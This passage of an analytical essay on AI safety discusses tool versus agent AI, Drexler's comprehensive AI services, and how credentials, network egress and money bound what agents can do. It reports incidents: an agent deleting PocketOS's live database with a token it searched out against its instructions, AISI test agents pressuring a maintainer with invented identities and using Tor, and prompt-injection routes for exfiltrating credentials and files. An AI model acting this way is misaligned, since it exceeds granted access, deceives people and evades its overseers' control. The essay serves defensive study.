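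Suppose the tool's search favors plans that the reviewer will approve. The nine obviously harmful plans drop down the list. The tenth stays, and it may look better than the 990 sound plans because its main harm is hidden. If it does, the tool proposes it every time and the reviewer accepts it. The reviewer is just as careful as in the first case, but the search now favors a plan whose harm the reviewer misses.

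In theory, then, approval is a good safeguard against plans that are bad by accident, but not against plans selected because people approve them. In practice, it also depends on whether reviewers read what they approve. The counterfactual oracle avoids selecting for approval because it is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, but this design doesn't suit a tool whose plans people are meant to read and use.

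### The plan to turn the tool into an agent

Stuart Armstrong, whose work on oracles appeared earlier, found a way for a tool to undermine the first premise without leaving its permitted actions. The argument in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) grew out of a discussion with Daniel Dewey. It runs as follows:

1. A user asks the tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources the user controls.
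2. The best plans use those resources most effectively.
3. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be cleverer and faster than anyone the user could hire.
4. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

A subtler plan might involve copying the tool's software into another system, or getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. In the second case, the tool would have much the same reach as an agent without anyone changing its code.

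Most of the argument works even if the tool doesn't want anything, though the title suggests that it does. Suppose a company asks for the cheapest way to run its warehouse. Hiring managers would cost $500,000 a year, buying ordinary software $200,000, and giving the tool control $50,000. A tool that ranks plans by cost will rank giving itself control first, just as a route planner may recommend the motorway without wanting anyone to drive on it. For this to happen, the tool only has to include its own deployment among the possible actions and use a score that leaves out the risks of deploying it.

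Without a preference, though, the tool has no reason to hide its proposals. The company can read "give this system control of the warehouse" and say no. It can also remove that option from the list or count the risk against it. Armstrong recognized that concealment requires more than this, and wrote that a tool might mislead people depending on how its programmers had set up its preferences. The argument therefore has two forms. In the weak form, a tool without preferences openly recommends more autonomy, and people have to resist good advice. In the strong form, which assumes that the third premise has already failed, the system also benefits when people accept.

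Commenters suggested telling the tool to do one thing and stop. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't help, since the plan can still be to build an agent. One commenter raised what may be the more realistic danger, that people will gradually make a tool more like an agent because each step seems like a good idea at the time.

### Drexler: good advice need not be persuasive advice

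If the trouble comes from rewarding a system for the reader's response, designers could try leaving that response out of the score. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that they can, because "effective advice" can mean either advice meant to produce a result or advice meant to produce a result *if the client follows it*.

An adviser that aims at results has to care whether the client follows the advice:

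expected result = chance of acceptance × value if followed + chance of refusal × value if refused

Suppose a business asks for advice, and the adviser can recommend an ambitious plan A or a modest plan B. Plan A has some alarming risks, but the estimate of its value already includes them. Suppose also that a plan is worth nothing to the business if the business refuses it.

| Advice | Value if followed | Chance of acceptance | Expected result |
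|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, risks stated | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Plan A, risks hidden | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Plan B, risks stated | 60 | 95% | 57 |

An adviser that maximizes the expected result will recommend plan A and hide the risks. If it had to state them, it would switch to plan B, which is worse for the client but easier to sell. An adviser that maximizes the value of its advice if followed also recommends plan A, but it gains nothing by hiding the risks, because the score is 100 either way.

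Drexler rightly calls such advice neutral. The score doesn't punish hiding the risks either, so the designers still have to reward accurate reporting separately. He would have the adviser offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, and let the client choose. The adviser would drop an option only if another was at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

This scoring changes both of the earlier examples. The despairing forecast would not score higher because of the patient's reaction, since it contains no plan to follow. Suicide might still score well as a plan if only cost and the disease count, but the tool would have to suggest it openly, and the patient could see that it was a terrible idea. Giving the tool control of the warehouse would still be the cheapest option, but the tool would have no incentive to push the company into it. Drexler's method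 supports the third premise but adds no support for the second. He acknowledges that people still need good options, and good assessments of them, to avoid plans that meet a goal in some perverse way.

Training could also bring the incentive back. Suppose developers score a diet adviser by the average result among people who follow its advice. Determined dieters get a result of 100 and the others get 40, so with equal numbers of each the average is 70. If the adviser words its advice so that only the determined dieters follow it, the average rises to 100, although nobody is better off. To avoid this, the developers would have to estimate how any given client would do if they followed the advice, instead of only observing those who did.

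Drexler's largest concession is that he expected market competition to favor systems that strongly manipulate people's choices, unless something counteracted it. If developers succeed by attracting users, the most popular systems may offer advice that is seductive rather than valuable, much as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. A company that trains its model on users' ratings is in a similar position, because a rating measures how much users like an answer, not what would happen if they followed it.

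### The predictions in hindsight

Karnofsky wrote that a tool should be "our default picture" of how general AI would work, since practically all software could run that way. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without waiting for a person's approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without suggesting it to the driver first, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) later separated two easily confused objections: nobody knows how to build a safe oracle, and even if somebody did, others would still have reasons to build agents.

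*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) appeared when the leading general models were mostly chatbots, and asked who had been right. One commenter credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing generative AI, but thought the essayist Gwern's prediction that agents would be more useful and valuable than tools was proving more accurate. Another commenter noted that a language model told to fill a cauldron would probably just fill it, without flooding the room to make sure. This counts against the fear that general systems, whether tools or agents, would take every instruction literally.

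Opinion was still divided in late 2025. Willison (2025) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expected the "year of agents" to more likely take a decade, if an agent meant something like an employee or an intern. Willison, who used a looser definition, had already accepted 2025 as the year of agents. The following February, Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy's enthusiastic comments on "Claws", agents that generally run on people's own hardware, take instructions by message and schedule tasks for themselves. By July, experimenters had put AI managers in charge of a real café and a real shop, where they dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026) still described complex, messy work as a key weakness.

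Karnofsky's forecast of tools by default held for a few years and then failed. People do find it tempting to connect a master program, and many now run one at home. His technical claim that planning can be separated from acting has held up better. *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* places reasoning and agents on the same branch of development as the first GPT models, with new methods added along the way. Developers didn't have to start again to get an agent, and the same model can advise a user on a plan and then carry it out. This separation is also why Tallinn thought the arrangement unstable.

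## Comprehensive AI services: bounded tasks with bounded resources

A ban on acting is easy to undo, so it helps to have another kind of limit. In 2019, Drexler proposed systems that may act as well as advise, but that each have a bounded job. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Drexler's report that year, defines an AI service as a system that works on a task within fixed limits on its results, resources and time. A program that drives a car to one address fits this definition, but a program told to make as much money as possible, with no end date, doesn't.

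Drexler expected a large collection of services to do everything useful that a single self-improving agent with its own goals could do. He called this model *comprehensive AI services* and used it to argue against the common picture of advanced AI as such an agent.

### A translator with unlimited knowledge

Drexler's main example is translation. People write about everything, so a perfect translator would need deep knowledge of subjects such as psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. It might know more than any person. But its job would still be to take in one text and return another, which a programmer would write as string → string. Each text is a separate episode, and nothing that happens in the world afterward affects how well the translator has done its job, so it gains nothing by planning for the future.

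Building a translator is also a task with an end. Suppose a hospital needs its discharge letters in a language that no existing service handles well. One service works out what the hospital wants and asks about anything unclear. Others design, train and test a new translator, and another monitors complaints after the release. The hospital gets a finished product that doesn't change until someone replaces it. The collection of services is "comprehensive" in that it can eventually cover any task by producing new services, though no single service can. AI also improves in this model, possibly very fast, because some systems build better ones, without any system having to rewrite itself.

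### Premises that need only a narrow role

Much of Drexler's argument works even if the model inside a service could do far more than its job requires.

Drexler makes this clearest in section 21 of his report, where he argues that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task. His evidence was Google's translation software of 2016. One version learned 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), no more than the version for a single pair, and it translated nearly as well. It also represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages. The training examples and the scoring were enough to set the task without a formal definition of translation. Drexler thought the danger lay in the task, because the same knowledge would be extremely dangerous in an autonomous company that maximized profit without limit.

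Language models have since provided better evidence than Drexler had when he wrote his report. People turn the same model into a translator, a tutor or a programmer by changing its instructions or training it a little more. When Drexler looked back at the report in 2023, he took this as support for it, because general ability had made specialized roles easier to fill.

However, a model can stray from a role that is set only by its instructions. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* (2026) describes how users got the app's new Advanced mode, which runs on a language model, to chat instead of translating. The model couldn't always tell text to translate from instructions to follow. The older Classic mode was unaffected. Even when it chatted, the translator could still only put text on the user's screen, so it could do little more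 than before. The same failure would be more serious in a service that could also send emails.

Drexler's section 2 distinguishes learning from competence. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate the two when they train a system, stop the training and release a fixed version, so testers can examine exactly what people will use.

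Shah objected that the worrying systems are those that learn or plan while they run, and that a fixed program can do this if it has an external memory. The difference is easy to write down:

- Without memory: answer = f(input)
- With memory: (answer, new notes) = f(input, old notes)

The function f stays the same in both cases. But in the second case, an answer in week ten can depend on everything that has happened since week one, recorded in notes the testers never saw. Language-model agents that keep notes between tasks work this way. Drexler's remedy is to control what a system retains and restart it from a saved state. So operators can have the separation if they maintain it, but a system that remembers last week's work is often more useful.

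In section 9.4, Drexler turns to controls at the boundaries between components. A component can't pass on information it doesn't have, whatever code it uses to communicate. This is close to a theorem of information theory. If X is a secret, Y is what a component receives and Z is what it sends out, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the information, in bits, that two things share. The theorem assumes that the component has no other source of information about X.

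Suppose the hospital has a million patients, so it takes about 20 bits to identify one of them. The hospital removes the name from a letter before sending it to the translator but leaves the ward and the date, which narrow the possibilities to 1,000 patients. The letter therefore reveals about ten bits. A weak translator might miss these clues, but even a brilliant one can't work out the other ten bits from the letter.

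This premise depends less on how capable the system is than Drexler's other premises do. General-purpose models weaken it in one way, by undermining its assumption about other sources. Drexler remarked that nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. That is true, but today's models have usually been trained on Wikipedia. An operator can still withhold the facts of a particular case, such as a patient list or a password, but can no longer assume that a translation system lacks knowledge of how banks or computer networks work, unless its developers took care to keep that knowledge out.

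Bostrom described "superpowers", such as hacking and social manipulation, that a superintelligent system might use to take control. In Section 31, Drexler points out that by Bostrom's definition, a system has a superpower only if it surpasses the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, so at most one system can have any given superpower. A system might hack far better than anyone can today and still not have a hacking superpower, if everyone else's defenses have improved as much.

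The distinction is correct, but how reassuring it is depends on who else has comparable systems. Drexler himself thought that automated research could open a large gap between the leading developer and the next. A system also doesn't need to outmatch civilization to do serious harm, since it could empty a company's bank account by outmatching only that company's defenses.

### The premise that needs narrow competence

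In section 8, Drexler argues that strong optimization makes a system safer if the task is bounded and resources have a cost. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, and a bus will never set a speed record. In the same way, a translation system that developers have optimized hard enough should lose every ability that doesn't help it translate. A simple score shows why:

score = quality − cost weight × computing used

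Suppose two translation systems both have a quality of 90, but one uses 10 units of computing and the other uses 14 because it can also plan routes for vehicles. If each unit of computing lowers the score by 1 point, they score 80 and 76. If the developers raise the penalty to 3 points, they score 60 and 48. Drexler notes that the penalty doesn't have to match the real price of computing, so developers can deliberately set it high to select against unwanted abilities. He wrote that the optimized parts of an AI development system would have no time left over to think about taking over the world.

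The argument requires that the score penalize resource use. Drexler has since written more broadly that optimization means minimizing the use of resources. A commenter on *how and why to read drexler on ai* (2026), a guide to his essays, called this false because a salesman wants to sell as much as possible. The commenter is right about open-ended goals, but Drexler's claim holds for a task with a fixed target and a budget.

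In section 9.3, he concluded that competencies far from such a system's task would be "reliably absent." A translation system, for example, would be unable to steer a vehicle. This has turned out to be wrong for the systems people use most. The same language model can translate a letter, write software and plan a journey. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) observes that the most competent systems in any one field are now general systems, which are fairly competent in every field.

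One reason is that developers rarely optimize for a single task. Suppose a company wants to offer 100 services. Building each one from scratch costs $2 million, for a total of $200 million. A general model costs $100 million, and adapting it to each service costs another $200,000, for a total of $120 million. If the company chooses the general model, its translator can also write software, because removing that ability would cost extra. The company has optimized as Drexler described, but across its whole range of products rather than for each task.

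The comparison with vehicles is also flawed, because passenger seats don't make a race car faster, but knowing chemistry does help a translator translate a chemistry textbook, as Drexler argues in section 21. The broader the knowledge a task draws on, the harder it is to say which abilities are unrelated to it. His two premises are in tension, since he recommends training on text about everything (section 21) but relies on the system not picking up skills from that text (section 9.3).

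Researchers have since trained general models further on translation, which partly tests whether specialization removes other abilities. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) reports that a model with a billion parameters lost between 6.3 and 8.1 points on general tests, depending on the language pair, so its other abilities weakened but didn't disappear.

Even that loss is avoidable. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three ways of training the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Adjusting all the parameters made it worse at other tasks. Adjusting only the parts most important for translation, less than 5% of the total, produced a better translator that kept its general abilities. Adjusting the same number of parameters in randomly chosen parts improved its translation far less.

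Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid the loss. *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that models trained heavily on pairs of translated sentences start to resemble older translation systems. They lose control over how formal a text sounds and have trouble with unfamiliar subjects and words whose meaning depends on context. The survey treats this as damage to prevent. *Tower+* (2025) found that specialized translation models did much worse than general ones when users also gave instructions about the translation. Tower+'s developers mixed a small amount of instruction-like text into an early stage of training to preserve general abilities. Narrow training weakens the flexibility that users need when they want a letter translated politely or at half the length.

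None of these experiments applied the heavy penalty on computing that Drexler had in mind, so they don't refute section 8. A company could probably still build a translator that can't do anything else, and Google's Classic mode comes close. Narrow systems are possible, as Drexler said, but he was wrong to expect developers to end up with them by default.

General models also remove one way to monitor a system. In section 9.7, Drexler imagines a service that organizes food production. If it sent a separate chemistry service a request for instructions on making a nerve poison, a monitor could see the request and raise an alarm. A single model that covers both subjects doesn't need to send a request, so a monitor would have to detect the dangerous reasoning inside the model or in its output.

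Drexler accepted part of this in 2023. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but language models had shown that one technology could provide many of them. In 2019 he had also argued that a unified agent would be harder to build because its makers would have to put every ability into one system. He now thought language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively.

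### A bounded planner can write an unbounded plan

Giving a system a bounded task is also supposed to remove dangerous incentives. Theorists have long worried that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reasons to acquire money, resist shutdown and gather more computing power. A translation system that finishes its task in a second has no use for money, continued operation or extra computing power a year later. Shah notes that a service could still seek these things if they helped it complete the task within its time limit.

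Commenters on Shah's summary disagreed about whether strong optimization would lead a bounded system to break out. One thought it would, because real boundaries are full of holes that designers don't recognize. Another argued that more training would presumably make AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, better at Go long before it tried to seize another computer. Shah, assuming that competence takes practice, explained that a system's first attempts to escape would be clumsy and wouldn't help with its task, so training would discourage them before it became good at escaping.

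This explanation fits AlphaZero better than a language model. A general model may already know about programming and computer security when it starts a job, and may need no practice to spot a flaw it can exploit. If its developers then train it to finish difficult tasks, its first attempt to get around a restriction may succeed, and training would reinforce that behavior.

Wei Dai, another commenter, raised a more basic problem. Suppose someone asks a planning service how to cure cancer. The service works for an hour, uses a fixed amount of computing and stops, so it meets every part of the definition. But the plan might take decades to carry out, and it might involve deceiving anyone who would object. Shah agreed that the plan could contain dangerous goals even if the planner had none. He thought goals in a plan would be easier to deal with, because people could read the plan, or another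 service could check it against a model of what people approve of.

Dai replied that someone in a hurry could skip the checks and connect the planner to the internet through something like Tallinn's "master" program. A third commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a task for software and would have people divide it into smaller tasks. McCluskey also expected senior officials to restrict access to the most powerful planning services.

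That is a reasonable reading of Drexler, but it makes safety depend heavily on whoever sets the task. A limit of one hour and a fixed computing budget restricts what the planner can do during that hour, but not the effects of carrying out the plan. Limiting those effects requires bounding the goal and having a person or another system check the plan before anyone acts on it.

### Would a single agent do the work better?

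Drexler argues in section 12 that unified, self-improving agents offer no compelling value because services could do the same work. His critics doubted this claim more than any other in his report.

Shah expected AI services to come first but unified agents to outcompete them later. He pointed to image recognition and language processing, where researchers once built systems from separate, hand-designed parts but later got better results by training one large network on the whole task. Drexler replied by email that a unified agent seems simpler and more efficient only because people imagine it as a closed box without asking what is inside. He argued that the agent would still have to do all the work that separate services would do.

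Shah then split the disagreement into two questions. The first was whether advanced systems will consist of parts that people can understand or be opaque and tightly integrated, and he and Drexler disagreed about this. The second was whether opaque systems will pursue long-term goals. Shah thought it reasonable to predict that even opaque systems would specialize in bounded tasks and wouldn't search widely for long-term plans, but he still worried that training might produce a system with unintended aims.

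Shah has been largely right about integration, since one network now does what Drexler expected many to do. But an integrated network need not have a lasting goal, and a general model that translates a page and stops is still performing a service. The success of general models therefore counts strongly against Drexler's forecast of how AI would be built, but much less against his claim that great ability doesn't require an agent with open-ended aims.

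Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but that less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo used the essay itself as his example. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he revised that impression as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide this work between a service that understood the ideas and another that wrote about them. People also use much the same mental abilities for most tasks, so developers would save effort by building those abilities once. If the resulting system could pick up new tasks as quickly as a person, it would no longer look much like a service.

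Most of this has held true for language models. They write essays without relying on another system for understanding, and they learn many new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Drexler can reply that "write this essay by Friday" is still a bounded task, whatever abilities it takes. That reply works if a service is a kind of job, but not if the service is safe because the system doing the job is weak. In that case, a powerful general model is the kind of component Ngo thought would be hard to make safe.

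Ngo also asked what would combine the services. An overseer that assigned work to the other services would need broad knowledge, great skill at planning, and enough time to complete long projects. If it had its own goal, it could use every service under it to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, and that they would then disagree about whether it could compete with an undivided one. Even so, Ngo thought a superintelligent system of services was much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent, and he valued the model more as a research program than as a prediction.

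The essayist Scott Alexander was more sympathetic. In *Book Review* (2019), he wrote that much of Drexler's model now seemed like common sense, and that he was worried not to have thought of it himself. But he had three doubts:

- Some tasks, such as planning a defense against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need general intelligence.
- Agents might be easier to train than services, for example if developers let AI systems teach themselves in simulated worlds.
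- Intelligence might be hard to separate from agency, because a good thinker chooses what to read, whom to ask and which part of a problem to tackle first.

Drexler answered the first doubt by arguing that a system with general knowledge and the ability to learn quickly could still provide a service. Language models have partly resolved the second in his favor, because they acquired broad knowledge mainly by predicting text, without first having to survive in a simulated world. Drexler noted in 2023 that this made him less worried about that kind of training. The third doubt remains stronger. A research assistant that decides which pages to open as it works is more useful than one that can only read what its user pastes in. Such an assistant's job can still end when it delivers the report, but it takes many more actions along the way than a translator does.

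### Safety without a box

Drexler hopes that many capable AI systems could check and compete with one another. For example, one could propose a design while others with no stake in its success looked for its faults. His model doesn't rely on confining AI in many small boxes. In section 33, he argues that competitive AI won't be confined at all. Developers around the world will have similar methods, so there will always be more AI outside any box than inside it.

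In section 12.10, Drexler writes that services "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling powerful agents. They could make it worse, because a collection of services that can build anything can also build a dangerous agent. He thinks someone probably will build one unless others prevent it, and he sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. His list of risks in section 14 also includes criminals with better tools, addictive products that please the people they harm, and groups of services that begin to behave like an agent though nobody designed them to.

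Drexler's main answer to dangerous agents, in section 32, was that services could build strong defenses before such agents arrive. Wei Dai questioned whether there would be time, because if people could assemble an agent from existing services, the first dangerous agents would appear almost as soon as the services did. Shah guessed that Drexler would say an agent wouldn't be much more capable than the services around it, though Shah expected unified agents to work better. Dai replied that if agents had so little advantage, ordinary policing would be enough and Drexler wouldn't have needed a special plan for them. Drexler strengthened Dai's objection in 2023 by conceding that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought and that people would probably develop them.

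Drexler restated his position in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026). He now describes intelligence as a resource that people can direct through structured workflows. His model is a large human project, such as building a spacecraft. Several teams propose plans, managers choose one, and departments carry out their parts on fixed budgets while inspectors look for problems. AI systems could fill most of these roles, and people would make the important choices with AI advice. He had summed up the idea in the title of a January 2025 essay in the same series, *AI Prospects*, "AI Safety Without Trusting AI."

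This version is at almost no disadvantage to general-purpose models, because the model in each role doesn't have to be narrow. But it leaves largely unexplained why people would keep to such a structure. A commenter on *how and why to read drexler on ai* complained that Drexler asserts that workflows can replace agents but doesn't develop the point. The guide itself presents his essays as neither a prediction of how people will build AI nor quite a prescription. On that reading, he is describing an option that others have overlooked, which is a fair defense of the essays but makes them weak evidence about what will happen.

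The structure also needs its members to fail in different ways. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one harmful plan in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one harmful plan in 1,000. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three will miss one in ten, the same as a single reviewer. Drexler recognized in 2019 that such checks depend on diversity, and thought separate, specialized systems would provide it naturally. A company that would otherwise fill every role with the same general model has to create that diversity deliberately, by using different developers' models or training its own in different ways.

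Planning and execution also have to be kept separate. In Drexler's original proposal, a planning service might have been unable to carry out its plans because it had never learned how. A general model assigned to write plans usually has the skills to carry them out too, and it can do both jobs if it gets the password of the system meant to execute them.

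## Credentials, network access and money

A planner that obtains a password is no more competent than before, but other systems will now carry out its commands. Network access and money also expand what a system can do.

### What a credential adds

Suppose a furniture shop keeps 5,000 orders in a database and asks an AI agent how many are late. The agent can type any command. Without a password, every command returns an error. With a read-only password, the agent can count the late orders, but it can also read every customer's address. With the administrator's password, one mistaken command could erase all 5,000 orders. The database checks only the password, so it would run the agent's mistaken command just as it would run one from the administrator.

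A weak credential therefore lets the shop use an agent it doesn't fully trust. Anthropic similarly says that companies can deploy a database agent far more broadly if it can only read data than if it can change live data.

Withholding a credential can be an unusually strong barrier. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a computer testing a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. Greater competence doesn't help a system guess a random number. To get past this barrier, the system would have to find a copy of the key, exploit a flaw in the software that checks it, or persuade someone who has it to share it. Copies are often the weak point because people carelessly leave them in files.

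### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, an AI agent found a key in this way and used it to delete the live database of PocketOS, whose software manages rentals. Alger (2026), in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent*, retells the story from a post by the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes before they go live. When it hit a credential mismatch, it decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for a token that would authorize this and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

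The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the volume's backups. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident database, reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

The agent's token was valid and, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, carried broad permissions on Railway although it was meant for a limited function. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The agent ignored those instructions, and Railway's servers accepted the deletion command.

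Several narrower grants would probably have prevented the disaster or made it much smaller:

| Narrower grant | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A token that works only for its intended function | Railway rejects the deletion |
| A token that works only in the staging environment | The agent deletes test data at worst |
| No access to files outside the task | The agent doesn't find the token |
| Backups under a separate credential | The company loses the database but can restore it |

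These measures are all ordinary security practice and none requires a better model, which is good evidence for the defenders of restrictions. But the incident also supports the sceptics, because nobody had decided to let the agent delete live data. The agent widened its own access by searching, whereas a less competent program would have stopped at the mismatch and reported an error.

### Data and commands that leave by permitted routes

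Egress, or outgoing network traffic, is easy to underestimate. Suppose an operator lets a sandboxed agent fetch web pages but forbids it to upload files. To fetch a page, the agent has to send the page's address, which can be several hundred characters long. By adding a stolen 40-character key to the end of the address, the agent can send the key to whoever runs the website without breaking the rule against uploading files.

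In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher playing the attacker emailed an employee a prompt with a friendly request to run it. Most of the prompt looked like routine instructions, but one setup step told Claude to read the employee's stored cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The team ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times.

This result comes from one well-made prompt, so it doesn't mean that 96% of such attacks would work. Attacks succeed far less often on a prompt injection benchmark, where Anthropic reports a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to its defenses. In the exercise, the instructions came from the user. Anthropic's defenses inside the model compare requests with what the user wants, so they had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic adds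 that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

The theft needed both a credential that Claude could read and a route out of the computer. Anthropic concludes that only controls in the environment could have stopped it, by keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't read them and blocking the outgoing request. Either control alone would have stopped the theft in all 25 runs, however Claude interpreted the prompt.

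Blocking a request is harder when it goes to an address the product needs. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its list of approved addresses included them. An outside party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could exploit this:

1. The attacker gets a file with hidden instructions into the folder that the user shares with Claude. The file also contains a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
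2. Claude follows the instructions and reads other files in the folder.
3. Claude uploads those files to Anthropic's servers with the attacker's key, so they end up in the attacker's account.

The program that checked outgoing traffic allowed the upload because the address was approved. Unlike the attacker in the employee exercise, who wanted to steal a credential, this attacker supplied one, which made it possible to send stolen files through an otherwise harmless address. Operators therefore have to control which credentials an agent can use as well as which ones it can leak.

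This case is why Anthropic's engineers now think of their list of approved addresses as a capability grant. If each of ten approved sites offers 50 functions, the list allows 500 operations, and whoever wrote it probably had only a few in mind. Anthropic fixed the problem by checking who sent a request as well as where it was going. Traffic to its servers now has to carry the session's own token, and the checking program rejects any other key. The program runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

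Agents can also use network access to send commands and to message people outside. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found this out during a hacking test in July 2026. It had given the agents open internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents went beyond the test and acted on the real internet, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

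In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. AISI also can't say to what extent the agent believed it was still inside a fictional test.

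The agents wrote to strangers over a connection that AISI had opened for downloads, so they hadn't escaped from anything. Narrower access could have let them download from code-sharing sites but not post there, and would have blocked the anonymous file-transfer and messaging routes altogether. AISI is now building finer network controls into these tests, and its staff will have to justify internet access each time.

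### Money, computing power and labor

AISI's vigilant maintainer was one of several obstacles. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, relays an account in which Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge in any run where it misbehaved, partly because of the platforms' own defenses and partly because it ran out of tokens. Tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, take computing power to process, so the agents had in effect run out of money.

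Money is the most flexible resource because it buys the others. An agent with $200 on a prepaid card could rent one graphics processor at $2 an hour for 100 hours, or 100 processors for one hour. It could instead hire a freelancer at $20 an hour for ten hours, who can make phone calls, collect a parcel or open an account in their own name. The freelancer may also have the internet access that the agent's sandbox lacks.

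The card limits how much the agent can spend, but not what it can achieve with the money. The agent could pay a freelancer for ten hours of work to design a leaflet or to open a bank account. It could also exceed the limit if it can earn money and add it to the card.

People are increasingly giving agents tools to move money. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined more than 1,000 publicly listed finance tools for AI agents and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools could carry out transactions, such as transferring assets or trading, rather than only read and analyze data. The figures cover the tools on offer, so they don't show how much money agents moved or whether every tool worked as advertised.

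### Can models get these resources for themselves?

Withholding money and accounts from a system gives much less protection if the system can obtain them on its own. AISI tests for this ability with RepliBench, a set of tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

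On 11 of the benchmark's 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy on the new computers and keeping access to them. Today's models would presumably do better.

A high score on separate tasks doesn't make the whole plan likely to work. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. It would also have to remain undetected throughout, and AISI's tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. But a model that can try again after a failure has much better odds.

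It is less clear how much identity checks help. The trends report averages scores across groups of tasks, so it doesn't show how often a model fails at identity checks. The July 2026 incident offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. The agent created several false identities on GitHub, which doesn't require new users to show a passport. A false name and an email address wouldn't be enough at a bank, which does require one. But the agent might get past the bank's check by hiring someone with a real passport, so the check works only if the agent lacks the money to do that.

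The agent also left behind its accounts and public instructions for using them. Later agents working on the same challenge found the accounts and took them over, so AISI could not cut off access just by ending a run. A limit on what one agent can obtain may therefore be too weak if several agents can pool what they get.

Trying to get around a barrier can also expose an agent. GitHub's network restrictions blocked some of the agent's traffic, so it used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The Tor traffic triggered an alarm, and AISI shut everything down within an hour.

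### Narayanan and Kapoor: power over intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general theory of AI safety on the importance of such resources. They argue that power is what counts, and that people who worry about AI pay too much attention to intelligence. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

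Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control in two steps. Greater capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, so people have to prevent one of the two steps. Those who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep power from a very capable system, and they try to give it good goals instead. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit its power. They recommend least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs, along with automatic cut-offs and actions that people can reverse.

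Part of their case is that a model often lacks the information to determine whether it is doing harm. A request for a persuasive email could be for an advertisement or a fraud. Distinguishing them would require a great deal of information about the user, and giving the model that information would violate least privilege and create more data to steal. They would rather stop the fraud later, with email filters and browser protections. Anthropic's exercise strongly supports their case, since Claude had no good way to recognize the theft and blocking outgoing traffic would have stopped it.

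The PocketOS case fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. They expect a system to prove itself in less important work before anyone gives it access to consequential decisions, which assumes that somebody decides what access it gets. At PocketOS, the system got access through credentials in a file, without anyone deciding to grant it.

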